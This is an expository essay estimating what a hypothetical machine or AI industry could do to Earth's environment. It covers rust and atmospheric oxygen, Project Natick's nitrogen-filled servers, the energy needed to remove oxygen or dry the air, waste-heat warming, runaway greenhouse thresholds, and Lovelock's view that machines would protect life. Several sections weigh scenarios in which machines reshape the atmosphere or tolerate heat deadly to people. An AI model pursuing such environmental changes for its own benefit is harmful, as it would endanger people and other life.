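Steel rusts in the open only when a film of water covers it. The water can come from rain, dew or just damp air, and the film may be only a few molecules thick. Alcántara, de la Fuente and colleagues (2017), in *Marine Atmospheric Corrosion of Carbon Steel*, describe what follows as an electrochemical process, much like the one in a battery. At some points on the surface, called anodes, iron atoms dissolve and leave electrons behind:

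Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻

The electrons travel through the metal to other points, called cathodes, where oxygen dissolved in the film takes them up:

O₂ + 2H₂O + 4e⁻ → 4OH⁻

The dissolved iron combines with the hydroxide (OH⁻), and more oxygen turns the product into rust. Rusting requires both water and oxygen. In *Use ion beam techniques to study the coupling*, iron under a proton beam oxidised heavily in humid air but took up no extra oxygen in any of the other atmospheres tested.

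The corrosion rate usually depends on how fast oxygen gets through the film of water to the metal. A thick film slows the oxygen down, while a very thin one conducts too poorly for the reactions to continue. Corrosion is fastest in between, at a thickness of about 10 micrometres in some experiments and several tens of micrometres in others, according to *A New Experimental Method for in Situ Corrosion Monitoring*. A surface that repeatedly dries and gets wet therefore rusts faster than one that stays under deep water.

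Removing some of the oxygen from the air would slow rusting but not stop it. In the computer model from *Corrosion rates under charge-conservation conditions* (2023), the metal's voltage falls when oxygen is scarce, until iron dissolves only as fast as the remaining oxygen can take up the electrons the iron releases. Where the oxygen supply limits the rate of rusting, halving the oxygen in the air would roughly halve that rate.

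Some corrosion would continue without oxygen. In acidic water, hydrogen ions take electrons from the metal and become hydrogen gas. Certain microbes that use sulfate instead of oxygen also corrode buried pipelines, and they would thrive without oxygen. *Current developments of nanoscale insight into corrosion protection by passive oxide films* (2018) describes the oxide skin on metals such as stainless steel and aluminium as the best protection for them. Oxygen helps repair this skin after a scratch, although water can too. Without oxygen or water, bare metal surfaces that slide against each other can weld together, a known problem for spacecraft.

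Pollution speeds up rusting. Sulfur dioxide, which comes mainly from smelting and from burning coal and oil, is about 2,600 times more soluble in water than oxygen, so even a trace in the air can have a large effect in the film of water on the metal. It forms sulfuric acid, which reacts with the iron to make iron sulfate. The sulfate then reacts with water and oxygen to form rust, releasing the acid to react with more iron. Chloride from sea salt drives a similar cycle through hydrochloric acid. Most of the salt falls out of the air within a few kilometres of the coast.

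Salt also lets metal get wet in drier air. In *Influence of Rust Layer on Corrosion-Critical Humidity in Outdoor Environments*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite measurements in which a surface with common salt on it became wet at 77% relative humidity, and one with magnesium chloride, another sea salt, at only 34%. They also used sensors to record the corrosion of steel at five sites in China for a year. They defined the threshold for corrosion as the humidity at which the corrosion current reached 10 billionths of an ampere. This was close to 100% for fresh metal, but rust lowers it because rust is porous and draws in moisture. On their fitted curve for loose, early rust, the threshold is about 75% for a layer 10 micrometres thick and 58% for one of 20 micrometres. How dry the air must be to protect steel therefore depends on the salt and rust on its surface.

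### Where metal lasts longest

Engineers classify outdoor air by how much metal it removes in a year. The international standard, ISO's *Corrosion of metals and alloys* (2012), known as ISO 9223, has six classes:

| Class | Steel lost in first year (micrometres) | Zinc lost in first year (micrometres) | Typical outdoor places |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | up to 1.3 | up to 0.1 | Certain deserts, central Antarctica |
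| C2 | 1.3–25 | 0.1–0.7 | Rural areas, small towns, most deserts |
| C3 | 25–50 | 0.7–2.1 | Cities, coasts with little salt |
| C4 | 50–80 | 2.1–4.2 | Polluted cities, industrial areas |
| C5 | 80–200 | 4.2–8.4 | Heavily polluted or salty areas |
| CX | 200–700 | 8.4–25 | Hot, humid coasts with salt spray or extreme pollution |

Steel in the worst air can lose more than 500 times as much metal as steel in the best, and all these places have the same share of oxygen. The differences come from water, salt, sulfur and temperature. The standard estimates the time a surface spends wet by counting the hours when the humidity is above 80% and the temperature above freezing. When no one has measured corrosion at a site, engineers can estimate the first-year loss of steel, r, in micrometres:

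r = 1.77 × P^0.52 × exp(0.020 × RH + f) + 0.102 × S^0.62 × exp(0.033 × RH + 0.040 × T)

P is the amount of sulfur dioxide and S the amount of chloride that settle on each square metre, in milligrams per day. RH is the average relative humidity in per cent, and T is the average temperature in °C. The term f is zero at 10 °C and negative at other temperatures.

For a mildly polluted town at 10 °C and 75% humidity, with P and S both at 10, the formula gives 34 micrometres. Drying the air to 40% humidity would reduce this to about 15 micrometres, as would cutting the sulfur dioxide to a tenth without changing the humidity. The estimates are rough (ISO gives an uncertainty of −33% to +50%), but they suggest that a machine industry could save a lot of steel by cleaning its smoke, which would also benefit air-breathing animals.

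Machines can also get dry air indoors. ISO puts heated offices and museums in corrosivity class C1, along with central Antarctica. Warming air lowers its relative humidity, because warm air can hold more water vapour. When a heater or a rack of computers warms air from 15 °C to 25 °C, a relative humidity of 80% falls to about 43%.

### Fire

Oxygen also feeds fires, and machines contain many flammable materials, such as plastics, oil and cable insulation. Some warehouses and archives prevent fires by adding nitrogen until the air is about 15% oxygen, too little for most flames. If the whole atmosphere had this little oxygen, wildfires like the one that destroyed power lines at Iron Mountain could not spread.

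Removing a third of the atmosphere's oxygen, and none of its nitrogen, would lower the oxygen concentration to 15%. People on the coast would then get about as much oxygen in each breath as people now get in Cusco, Peru, at 3,400 metres. Machines would therefore get most of the fire-safety benefit before people at sea level began to suffocate. Some fires would still start, because overheating lithium-ion batteries can release oxygen from their own electrodes.

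### Project Natick

The best-known test of computers in oxygen-free air began in 2018, when Microsoft sank a steel cylinder the size of a shipping container off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. It was filled with servers and dry nitrogen. Seawater cooled the servers. According to DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, the company left 855 servers there (Microsoft says 864) for 25 months and eight days and ran another 135 in an ordinary data centre on land. Six of the underwater servers failed (0.7%), compared with eight of those on land (5.9%).

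Microsoft's summary that the underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land matches these counts. The underwater servers probably did fail less often, but with only 14 failures in all, chance could account for much of the gap. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the land rate to the underwater rate runs from about 3 to 24.

The trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from removing oxygen. The cylinder also kept out humidity, its temperature was steadier than on land, and nobody was inside to jostle the equipment while replacing parts. Microsoft's team suspected that the nitrogen and the absence of people mattered most, while DCD reports that the company also credited the steady temperature. To separate these explanations, Microsoft would have needed more groups of servers, such as one in dry air with normal oxygen levels and another in nitrogen with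 regular visits from technicians.

A much larger study suggests that dryness may explain a good part of it. *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016) analysed failures among more than a million disks in nine Microsoft data centres over 1.5 to 4 years. Disks made up 89% of component failures. Humidity seemed to affect them much more than temperature did, and the extra failures in damp air came mostly from controllers and connectors, the parts exposed to it. Big temperature swings coincided with fewer failures, because they usually happened when the air was dry. The study was observational, but the team also found corroded parts when they inspected two humid sites. In humid data centres, putting the disks at the back of the server, where other parts have already warmed the air, reduced failures significantly.

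The same study found that keeping the air dry was not worth the expense. Some of the data centres cooled their servers by blowing outside air through the building, which let in more humidity. This method cost about $0.70 per watt of capacity to build, compared with $2.50 for chillers, and used much less electricity. Manousakis and colleagues calculated that these savings far outweighed the cost of the extra failures, since software could move work away from a broken disk. If companies will not pay for chillers to keep their disks dry, an industry is unlikely to alter the whole atmosphere for that reason.

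Noelle Walsh, who ran Microsoft's data-centre division, told DCD in 2024 that the company was not building any more underwater data centres, though she said of the project, "My team worked on it, and it worked." Experts quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* doubted that the idea had ever been practical for businesses. Meanwhile, a Chinese company, Highlander, had put a commercial data centre in the sea off Hainan.

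The trial did not require changing the sea or the atmosphere. At normal pressure, a container of that size holds less than 100 kilograms of nitrogen. A small machine can separate that much from ordinary air and release the remaining oxygen outside.

### Removing oxygen from the whole atmosphere

Burning fuel is the most familiar way to use up the atmosphere's 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen, but the world does not have enough fuel. Coal, oil and gas hold very roughly 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, and each kilogram of carbon needs 32 ÷ 12, or about 2.7 kilograms of oxygen, to burn. Burning it all would take

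5 × 10¹⁵ kg × 32 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ kg,

or about 1% of the oxygen. The hydrogen in the fuel and larger estimates of the reserves could raise this to 2% or so. Burning every plant and animal would take only about another 0.1%.

Rock could absorb far more. Basalt, the dark rock that makes up most of the ocean floor, is about 10% iron oxide by weight in its ferrous form (FeO), which can take on more oxygen:

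4FeO + O₂ → 2Fe₂O₃

A kilogram of basalt can absorb about 11 grams of oxygen this way. Absorbing all the oxygen in the atmosphere would take about 1.1 × 10²⁰ kilograms of basalt, enough to cover all the world's land to a depth of 240 metres. At the present extraction rate of about 100 billion tonnes of material a year, digging it up would take a million years. Solid basalt also reacts slowly, so the industry would have to crush it to powder.

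Liquefying air and separating out the oxygen is faster. Industrial plants use about 0.2 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen. The table compares this with the energy used in other steps an industry might need, assuming that crushing a tonne of rock takes 20 kilowatt-hours and that the launch system wastes no energy.

| Step, for all the oxygen | Energy (joules) | Time at present world energy use | Time at the power of all sunlight the Earth absorbs |
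|---|---|---|---|
| Separate it by liquefying air | 8.5 × 10²³ | 1,400 years | 80 days |
| Crush enough basalt to absorb it | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 13,000 years | 2 years |
| Launch it away from the Earth | 7.4 × 10²⁵ | 120,000 years | 19 years |

Once separated, the oxygen would still have to be stored or disposed of. As a liquid, it would cover all the world's land 7 metres deep and have to be kept at about −183 °C, which would take additional energy. Any that boiled off would return to the air. To remove it permanently, the industry would have to bind it in rock or send it into space, and both take much more energy than the separation.

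People would die well before the oxygen ran out. In La Rinconada, where each breath contains about half as much oxygen as at sea level, many residents have chronic mountain sickness, and people have not managed to settle permanently much higher. Miners at the Aucanquilcha mine in Chile worked at about 5,950 metres but chose to live several hundred metres lower. If half the world's oxygen disappeared, people on the coast would get about as much oxygen per breath as residents of La Rinconada do now, and any further loss would soon leave them with less than people get in the highest permanent settlements.

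Mountain cities would reach that limit sooner. La Paz, at around 3,600 metres, would reach it after the air lost only about a sixth of its oxygen. Fish would suffer too, because the amount of oxygen in surface water is proportional to the amount in the air. Warm fresh water now holds about 8 milligrams of oxygen per litre, and many fish are under stress below 5.

Removing half the atmosphere's oxygen by liquefaction would take as much energy as the world now uses in 700 years, not counting disposal. In return, the industry's steel would rust at about half the present rate.

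### What the industry could do instead

Royce's *Material Systems for Demanding Environments* puts the annual cost of corrosion at 3.4% of global economic output. Rust is only part of that, accounting for "only a fraction (albeit substantial)" of material losses, according to the National Research Council's *Research Opportunities in Corrosion Science and Engineering* (2011). But even if removing oxygen from the air would save the entire cost of corrosion, and a machine industry of today's size spent 3.4% of its energy on separating it, the work would take 42,000 years.

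Replacing rusted steel would take far less energy than separating the oxygen from the air. The world has about 30 billion tonnes of steel in use, and making a tonne from ore takes about 20 billion joules, so replacing all of it would take about as much energy as the world now uses in a year. Separating out the oxygen would take 1,400 times as much.

Most steel does not need replacing if it is coated. Zinc corrodes slowly and protects the steel beneath it. In *Atmospheric Corrosion of Different Steel Types in Urban and Marine Exposure*, two samples of zinc-coated steel lost about 0.65 micrometres a year over 14 months in a city. At that rate, a typical coat of 85 micrometres would last about 130 years, although ISO warns against simply extending first-year results. On a salty tropical coast in class CX, the same coat might last only 3 to 10 years.

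Small changes to the steel's composition can also slow corrosion. Li and colleagues compared ordinary steel with a weathering steel containing 0.4% nickel and 0.36% copper, near the sea at Tianjin, China. After three months the two had corroded about equally. After a year, the weathering steel had formed a denser layer of rust that kept chloride away from the metal, and it was corroding more slowly. The industry could also build in a desert, where the air is already dry.

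Removing the planet's oxygen becomes easier to justify as the industry grows, because it takes the same energy however much steel there is to protect. Suppose that rust forced the industry to replace all its steel every 50 years, which is much worse than what happens today. With today's amount of steel, preventing rust would take 70,000 years to save as much energy as separating out the oxygen had used. With a thousand times as much steel, it would take 70 years. But a zinc coat adds less than a tenth to the energy needed to make a 5-millimetre steel plate. If the larger industry renewed such coats every 50 years instead of replacing the steel, the time needed would be closer to 900 years, and disposing of the oxygen would make it much longer. The energy required therefore rules out removing oxygen at anything like the industry's present scale, but is a weaker barrier for an industry a thousand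 times larger. An industry that size would release heat equal to about 15% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, which would already cause problems for organisms.

Industry also uses oxygen. Steelmakers blow it through molten iron to burn off carbon, chemical plants need it to make sulfuric acid, and chip factories use it to grow insulating layers on silicon. Air supplies it for only the cost of separation. If nearly all the oxygen disappeared, the ozone layer would thin, and more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and make plastics and cable insulation brittle.

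An industry that ran on electricity might even add oxygen to the air. Most iron ore is iron oxide, and smelters now remove its oxygen with carbon, which produces carbon dioxide. Passing an electric current through molten ore can release the oxygen as a gas instead:

2Fe₂O₃ → 4Fe + 3O₂

Each kilogram of iron made this way releases about 0.43 kilograms of oxygen. If the iron later rusts, it absorbs about the same amount and becomes an oxide much like the ore. Rusting machines therefore cannot use up the atmosphere's oxygen, however many the industry builds. Aluminium and silicon also come from oxides, so a growing stock of machines would slightly increase the oxygen in the air if smelters used electricity alone.

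Waste rock, by contrast, would absorb oxygen. A machine industry that mined and crushed basalt at a thousand times today's rate of extraction could, in principle, use up the atmosphere's oxygen in about a thousand years as a side effect. That assumes every grain reacts completely, but many would react only near the surface. The industry would presumably also extract iron from the rock, and electrically smelting just a third of that iron would release enough oxygen to cancel out what the other two-thirds could absorb.

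### Drying the air

Removing water would protect many machines more than removing oxygen would, because it would stop both rust and the short circuits that damp, salty dust causes. There is also much less of it to remove, since Trenberth and Smith estimate that the atmosphere holds about 1.27 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of water vapour, roughly a hundredth of the mass of its oxygen. But the oceans, which hold about 100,000 times as much water as the air, constantly replace what falls as rain. About 5 × 10¹⁷ kilograms evaporate each year, enough to replace all the vapour in the air about every nine days.

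An industry that wanted dry air would have to remove water at least that fast. An efficient dehumidifier uses about 0.4 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of water, so keeping up would take

5 × 10¹⁷ kg × 1.44 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 7 × 10²³ J a year,

or about 1,200 times present world energy use. Drying the planet's air would therefore use almost as much energy every year as separating out all its oxygen would use once. The true figure would be higher, because water evaporates faster into dry air.

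If an industry did manage to dry the atmosphere, rain would stop and nearly all land plants would die, along with the animals that eat them. Machines would have some problems too. Rain washes corrosive pollution off metal, and in heavily polluted places this can outweigh the harm done by the acid it brings, according to research that Alcántara and colleagues cite. Some parts also need moisture. In the 1940s, the graphite brushes that carry current in aircraft generators wore away to dust within hours at high altitude, because graphite slides smoothly only when the air contains some water vapour.

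Freezing the surface would be a more efficient way to dry the air. Air at −30 °C can hold only about a fiftieth as much water vapour as air at 20 °C, and steel barely rusts in central Antarctica. An industry could freeze the surface by blocking sunlight, but it would then lose that light on the ground. Its waste heat would also warm the surface, and each degree of warming lets the air hold about 7% more vapour.

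## Waste heat and how hot the Earth could become

A machine industry could not filter or neutralise its waste heat as it could its smoke and acid. Nearly all the energy it used would end up warming the air, water or ground, and the Earth can lose that warmth only by radiating it into space. The harm to life would depend mainly on how much energy the industry used and where that energy came from.

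### From energy use to temperature

Motors turn energy into heat through friction, and wires and chips do so through electrical resistance. Computing stores almost none of the energy it uses, so a server that draws 500 watts warms a room as much as a 500-watt heater does. Some energy takes longer to become heat. Smelted iron, for example, holds roughly a third of the energy used to make it and releases that energy as it rusts. Light and radio waves that escape into space carry energy away without warming the Earth, but very little.

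Making electricity from fuel adds more heat. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) notes that a typical coal plant releases two kilowatt-hours of waste heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it generates, and that nuclear plants are no better.

Hotter objects radiate more. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power from each square metre as σT⁴, where T is the temperature in kelvin and σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. In a stable climate, as much energy leaves the Earth as arrives:

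absorbed sunlight + industrial heat = σT⁴

Each term is in watts per square metre, averaged over the Earth's whole surface, and T is the temperature at the height in the atmosphere from which radiation escapes to space. Without industrial heat, the Earth absorbs 242 watts per square metre of sunlight and T is about 255 K (−18 °C), the temperature of the air about five kilometres up. The ground is warmer, averaging 288 K (15 °C), because greenhouse gases absorb most of the radiation it emits.

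If the ground warms in the same proportion as the air above it, industrial heat of Q watts per square metre changes the surface temperature to

288 × (1 + Q ÷ 242)^¼

For Q = 10, this gives about 291 K, or 3 °C of warming.

The real climate would warm more because of feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting snow uncovers darker ground. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) discusses how the Earth will respond as the Sun slowly brightens, including a three-dimensional simulation in which 15.5% more sunlight raises the average temperature to about 312 K. That is 24 °C of warming for roughly 37 extra watts per square metre. At the same rate, 10 watts per square metre would cause about 6.5 °C of warming. The usual estimate for carbon dioxide, about 3 °C for each doubling, implies 7 or 8 °C for 10 watts.

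| Industrial heat, compared with present energy use | Terawatts | Watts per square metre | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 19 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C | 0.02–0.03 °C |
| 10 times | 190 | 0.4 | 0.1 °C | 0.2–0.3 °C |
| 100 times | 1,900 | 3.7 | 1 °C | 2–3 °C |
| 270 times | 5,100 | 10 | 3 °C | 6–8 °C |
| 1,000 times | 19,000 | 37 | 10 °C | 24–28 °C, unless the oceans start to boil away |

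Curtis and Lugauer put today's waste heat at about 0.1 watts per square metre, more than twice the figure in the table. That would take about 50 terawatts over the whole Earth, far more than the world uses. Even at 0.1 watts per square metre, waste heat would be a small part of present warming, since the carbon dioxide people have added to the air traps more than 2 watts per square metre. An industry that ran on fossil fuels would therefore overheat the Earth with its carbon dioxide long before its waste heat did.

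Data centres produce very little of the total waste heat. The International Energy Agency estimates that they used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and projects about 1,000 in 2030. Spread over the Earth, that is 0.0001 watts per square metre in 2025 and 0.0002 in 2030, which would warm it by less than a thousandth of a degree. But *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) reports that data-centre demand has lately grown by 15% a year. If it somehow kept growing that fast, the heat from data centres alone would reach 10 watts per square metre in about 80 years.

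*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) projects that accumulating heat will breach critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years, even if the Earth's energy imbalance stays constant. This imbalance, the gap between the sunlight the Earth absorbs and the radiation it gives off, is now about 1 watt per square metre, and greenhouse gases cause nearly all of it. The heat from data centres is about a ten-thousandth of the imbalance, so it could hardly affect the projected date.

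Waste heat can matter more near the machines that release it, though some reports have exaggerated its local effect. After researchers reported that the land around data centres was warming, the blogger Andy Masley calculated that hot exhaust could explain at most 3% of the warming. He attributes the rest to the buildings themselves, which are hotter than the land they replaced.

### Which energy sources add heat

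*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, part 1) calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat that the Earth already receives. This is right for wind, because the Sun's warmth drives it and friction would turn its energy into heat even without a turbine.

Solar panels can add heat, because they are often darker than the ground they cover. For each watt of electricity, a panel adds roughly

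(share of light the ground reflects − share the panel reflects) ÷ panel efficiency

watts of heat. Suppose a panel reflects 10% of the light and turns 25% into electricity. On bright desert sand that reflects 35%, it adds about 1 watt of heat for each watt of electricity. On grassland that reflects 20%, it adds 0.4 watts. At sea it adds none, because open water is already darker than the panel. These figures are slightly too high, since the air would have absorbed some of the reflected light anyway.

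Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it is new heat. A nuclear plant adds about 3 watts of heat for each watt of electricity it generates, counting the electricity itself. Fossil fuels also add new heat, because the sunlight stored in them reached the Earth millions of years ago. A satellite that collected sunlight in space and beamed the power down would add a little over 1 watt of heat for each watt delivered, unless the light would have hit the Earth anyway.

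An industry could also keep its waste heat off Earth by operating in space. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production* (2026) suggests moving data centres into orbit, where radiators could send their heat directly into space. The data centres would only need to send their results back to Earth.

Ground-based solar power also has a limit on how much heat it can add to the Earth, while nuclear power does not. Clouds and air reflect about three-quarters of the sunlight that the Earth sends back to space. The surface reflects the rest, about 25 watts per square metre, so even perfectly black panels covering all the land and sea could add no more heat than that. Without feedbacks, that much heat would warm the Earth by about 7 °C. At that coverage, panels with 25% efficiency would supply about 24,000 terawatts of electricity, more than a thousand times the world's present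 energy use, but their shade would have killed nearly all plants before they covered the whole surface.

### A thousand years of growth

Amedeo Balbi and Manasvi Lingam, who study the conditions for life on other planets, examined waste heat in the journal *Astrobiology* in 2025. They asked how long a planet like the Earth could stay habitable if its energy use kept growing exponentially. Their temperature model is essentially the formula above, without feedbacks. For energy use they take

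P = P₀ × (1 + a)^t

where P₀ is the world's energy use in 1800, about 6,000 terawatt-hours a year, t is the number of years since then, and a is the annual growth rate. They tried growth rates of 1, 2 and 3%, and put the actual average since 1800 at about 2%.

Balbi and Lingam chose two thresholds for warming. The first is 6 °C, which caused biodiversity to collapse in one set of ecological models because species that lost their food or pollinators also died out. They also mention that at 12 °C, heat stress could make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for people, and that the temperature changed by about 10 °C in some past mass extinctions. The second threshold is 42 °C, at which the planet could begin to lose its water to space.

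Their formulas give these results:

| Threshold | Industrial heat needed | Years from 1800 at 1% growth | Years from 1800 at 2% growth | Years from now at 1% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological decline (6 °C) | 20 W/m², or 10,000 terawatts | 960 | 480 | 630 |
| Loss of liquid water (42 °C) | 180 W/m², or 91,000 terawatts | 1,190 | 600 | 850 |

Balbi and Lingam estimate that habitable conditions would be lost within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth if energy use grows by around 1% a year. They acknowledge that their times are probably too long because they leave out feedbacks. With the feedbacks estimated above, 8 or 9 watts per square metre would be enough to cause 6 °C of warming, but at 1% growth the Earth would reach that temperature only about 80 years sooner.

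A further calculation in the paper seems to contain an error. Balbi and Lingam imagine a planet that starts at the cold edge of the region around a star where water can stay liquid, and is pushed to the hot edge by waste heat. They conclude that its energy use could reach at most 0.85–0.9 on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. That is about 300–1,000 terawatts, which by their temperature formula would warm the Earth by no more than 0.6 °C. Their equation gives the same numbers if sunlight is entered in multiples of what the Earth receives instead of in watts per square metre. With the conversion, the limit for a star like the Sun is about 470,000 terawatts, which the planet would reach in about 1,350 years at 1% growth. The thresholds in the table do not depend on this calculation.

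Steady growth for so long is a much bigger assumption. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) argues that the historical record rules out a single exponential rate, because energy use has gone through distinct eras. It also cites ten scenarios other researchers developed for the next thousand years of technology, and energy use keeps growing in only four of them.

Heat might also slow growth by itself. In Curtis and Lugauer's economic model, warming reduces both output and productivity growth. In the long run, output can grow only as fast as technology reduces the heat released per unit of output. The warming in their simulations seems too fast, however. In their baseline, waste heat adds 1–2 °C by 2100, but heat that started at their figure of 0.1 watts per square metre and grew by 1.5% a year would add only about 0.1 °C. The model also bases its damage estimates on research on human economies,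 which probably suffer more from heat than a machine industry would.

Balbi and Lingam say their result holds whether the energy comes from the planet or from its star. In their model, a solar-powered industry adds as little as 30% of the heat that a nuclear-powered one of the same size does, because the planet would have absorbed the other 70% of the solar energy anyway. If energy use grows by 1% a year, this delays each threshold by only about 120 years.

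In Balbi and Lingam's model, an industry on the ground would run out of sunlight before it warmed the Earth by 42 °C, the point at which they expect the planet to lose its water. Even if panels caught every ray that reached the Earth, including the light that clouds now reflect, they would add only about 100 watts per square metre and cause 27 °C of warming. With the more realistic limit of 25 watts, the warming barely passes 6 °C, and only once panels cover the whole Earth. Balbi and Lingam recognise that going further would take mirrors or panels in space. Their claim therefore holds only for an industry that brings in extra sunlight from space. This difference is smaller in some climate models, where feedbacks make an extra 25 watts per square metre enough to start the loss of the oceans.

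### Boiling the oceans

People who write about AI sometimes say that a fast-growing machine industry would "boil the oceans". The oceans contain about 1.37 × 10²¹ kilograms of water, mostly at about 4 °C. Heating a kilogram from there to 100 °C takes 0.38 million joules, and turning it into steam takes another 2.26 million, so the total is

1.37 × 10²¹ kg × 2.64 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁷ J.

The world would take about six million years to use this much energy at the present rate, and the Earth would radiate the heat away long before then. Based on Nachtrieb and Smith's estimates, all the world's coal, oil, gas and uranium could supply less than a five-thousandth of the energy needed. Fusion could supply all of it, because the deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen) in seawater holds more than 4,000 times as much energy, but nobody can yet use this fuel in a commercial power plant.

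Nachtrieb and Smith define a "Kelvin Limit" at which waste heat brings the Earth's surface to 100 °C. They use σT⁴ alone and so assume that a warmer surface can always radiate more heat into space. By the surface formula above, reaching 100 °C would take about 440 watts of waste heat per square metre, or nearly 12,000 times present energy use.

Water vapour would become a problem much sooner. As the oceans warm, vapour builds up in the air until it blocks radiation from the ground, and only the upper atmosphere radiates into space. The temperature there depends on how water condenses and hardly changes as the ground gets hotter, so outgoing radiation levels off at a maximum. If incoming energy exceeds that maximum, the surface keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated, which climate scientists call a *runaway greenhouse*. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012) distinguishes this limit from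 the ordinary one set by σT⁴, which rises with temperature and so cannot cause a runaway.

Haqq-Misra, Wolf and Kopparapu (2026), in *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative–Convective Equilibrium Climate Model*, put the maximum at about 295 watts per square metre and cite a more detailed calculation that gives 282. Their model treats the whole planet as a single column of air and reaches the 295 maximum at a surface temperature of about 325 K (52 °C).

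The Earth now absorbs 242 watts of sunlight per square metre. As it warmed, its air would become damper and absorb more sunlight, so industry would have to add less than the 40–53 watts that today's figure implies. In the model of Haqq-Misra and colleagues, a planet at 52 °C would absorb about 275 watts from today's Sun, leaving industry to add only 20.

Three-dimensional models can include dry regions, which single-column models leave out. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, found that dry air over the subtropics lets extra heat escape, which delays the runaway. Clouds had the opposite effect in their model, because they rose as the planet warmed and trapped more heat. The runaway began when average sunlight at the top of the atmosphere rose from 341 to about 375 watts per square metre. Because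 the Earth reflects some of this sunlight, it absorbs only about 25 watts more. Haqq-Misra and Wolf cite another three-dimensional model in which the oceans last for 2.19 billion years as the Sun brightens, which implies a threshold nearer 50 watts.

These models add sunlight rather than industrial heat, but the two should have similar effects. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), a study of planets heated internally by their stars' gravity, treats heat from inside a planet as equivalent to absorbed sunlight. On that basis, a runaway greenhouse effect would begin when industry released 20–50 watts of heat per square metre, about 500–1,300 times present energy use.

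The oceans would still take a long time to evaporate. When the model of Haqq-Misra and colleagues reaches its maximum radiation, the air holds only as much water as a layer 1.4 metres deep over the whole planet. The steam also raises the air pressure, and with it the boiling point, so the last of the ocean disappears only at 374 °C, under about 270 times present air pressure. The total energy would still be of roughly the same size, because water needs less energy to vaporise at high pressure. The time depends on how much heat the Earth receives beyond the maximum it can radiate:

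| Heat the Earth cannot radiate away | Industrial heat, compared with present energy use | Time to evaporate the oceans |
|---|---|---|
| 10 W/m² | 800–1,600 times | 22,000 years |
| 100 W/m² | 3,200–4,000 times | 2,200 years |
| 1,000 W/m² | about 28,000 times | 220 years |

Most life on land would die long before the Earth reached the runaway greenhouse threshold. A surplus of 10 watts per square metre could warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by 1 °C in about a year. When Leconte and colleagues simulated a climate just below that threshold, some land was at around 100 °C, although the sea was much cooler.

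If an industry boiled the oceans and did not stop in time, few of its machines on the Earth's surface would survive the complete runaway. Once the oceans had gone, the ground would have to reach about 1,500 °C to radiate much more heat than before, according to the model of Haqq-Misra and colleagues. They warn that the model is unreliable at such temperatures, but the true figure would almost certainly be far above the 500 °C that NASA's silicon-carbide chips have survived.

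### Whether machines would keep organisms to cool the Earth

The British scientist James Lovelock thought that machines would need a cool planet and would therefore have to protect living things, which cool the Earth by removing carbon dioxide from the air. He is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings form a system that keeps the Earth fit for life. In his 2019 book *Novacene*, he predicted that AI systems would evolve into a new kind of being, which he called cyborgs although he imagined them without flesh. In *Gaia's Fever*, an extract from the book, he says that an ocean planet hotter than 47 °C cannot support life and that "even silicon-based intelligence would face an impossible environment".

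Lovelock supports the figure of 47 °C with several kinds of evidence. He says that people in Baghdad can just about live at that temperature, and that he and a colleague burned their own skin during the Second World War to find out when its cells suffered permanent damage. They got a burn within a minute at 50 °C, but none in five minutes below that. This evidence concerns hot days and human skin, whereas the limit for an ocean planet is an average over the whole surface and depends on water vapour.

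A planetary average of 47 °C is still a reasonable warning line. It is only 5 °C below the point where a runaway begins in the model of Haqq-Misra and colleagues. *Climate Sensitivity to Carbon Dioxide and Moist Greenhouse threshold of Earth-like planets* (2019) finds that at 47 °C (320 K), enough water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere for sunlight to split it and for its hydrogen to start escaping into space.

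But crossing that line would bring disaster more slowly than Lovelock thought. He wrote that the Earth would "comparatively quickly" become like Venus, while the 2019 study estimates that the oceans would take more than a billion years to escape to space. *Constraints on Climate and Habitability for Earth-like Exoplanets* (2017) finds that a planet at 57–77 °C could keep its oceans for tens to hundreds of billions of years. Some plants might also survive above 47 °C, since Haqq-Misra and Wolf use an average temperature of 50 °C as the limit for most land plants and 65 °C as the limit for all of them.

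Machines could also work at 47 °C, because cooling servers in air that hot takes relatively little energy. An industry on the Earth would mainly need to prevent runaway warming. Lovelock is therefore right that machines would have a reason to limit warming, but their limit could be far too hot for people. Large areas could become uninhabitable for people at an average temperature of about 27 °C, while machines might manage up to about 47 °C. Between those temperatures, the machines' own needs would do little to protect human life.

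Lovelock thought it "very unlikely" that the whole surface would get close to 47 °C in the imaginable future. He worried more that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption would strike an already warm Earth and disable its natural cooling. Machines might share that worry, but it gives them a reason to want reliable cooling from any source.

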